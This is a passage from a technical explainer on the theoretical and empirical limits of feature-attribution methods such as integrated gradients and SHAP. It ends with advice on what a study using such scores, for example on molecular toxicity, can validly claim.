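where each term is the user's success rate on one of the two kinds, taken for the model on which the user does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so nobody can guarantee to do better than a coin.

The proof needs two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around the example, with at least part of the baseline outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must also include functions with bends, as the class of ordinary neural networks does. The theorem does not apply to linear models or to an input that is simply present or absent. When a model's only input is of this kind, f(1) − f(0) is exactly what the user wants to know.

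Averaging over a benchmark cannot remove the limit, because the theorem is about the worst case. Even if integrated gradients gives the right direction for every model in a benchmark of a thousand, the class contains, for each of them, another model with the same scores and the opposite behaviour. The benchmark average is useful only if we have some reason to think that the real model resembles those in the benchmark. The conditions above are meant to check this assumption.

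The theorem does not establish how common such misleading models are, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with that of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one input at a time to see how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it tested single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions.

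These results concern small changes around an example, whereas a list of drivers records whether an input can matter at all. In the table, the score of 1 correctly shows that A, B and C use the input, but the score of 0 wrongly suggests that D does not. The theorems therefore do not rule out that integrated gradients is good at finding drivers but useless for advice on what to change. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate limit for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring groups of inputs instead of individual ones can avoid this limit.

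Someone with a precise question can often skip attribution and query the model. If L is the most the output can change per unit of input, then n random queries within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries find the effect of a single input 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows quickly when inputs have to change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

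### What a careful report can claim

Suppose a team relabels a set of real molecules by whether they contain certain functional groups, trains 20 networks on the new labels, and finds that integrated gradients recovers the groups with an average AUROC of 0.95. The team can claim that the method, with the stated baseline, finds functional groups of this size in networks of this design trained on these molecules. To support the claim, the team needs evidence that the networks used the groups, for instance that predictions changed when the team altered the groups. The team should also report the score of a simple rule that ignores the network, and the worst results as well as the average, since the average can be 0.95 even if the method failed completely on one network.

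The team cannot yet claim that the method correctly explains a network trained on measured toxicity. To test this, they would have to alter the atoms the method highlights, alter the same number of other atoms for comparison, and see which changes affect the network's predictions more. If altering the highlighted atoms has the larger effect, the team can say that the network relies on those atoms for the molecules tested. To say that those atoms make the molecules toxic, they would have to synthesise altered molecules and measure their toxicity.
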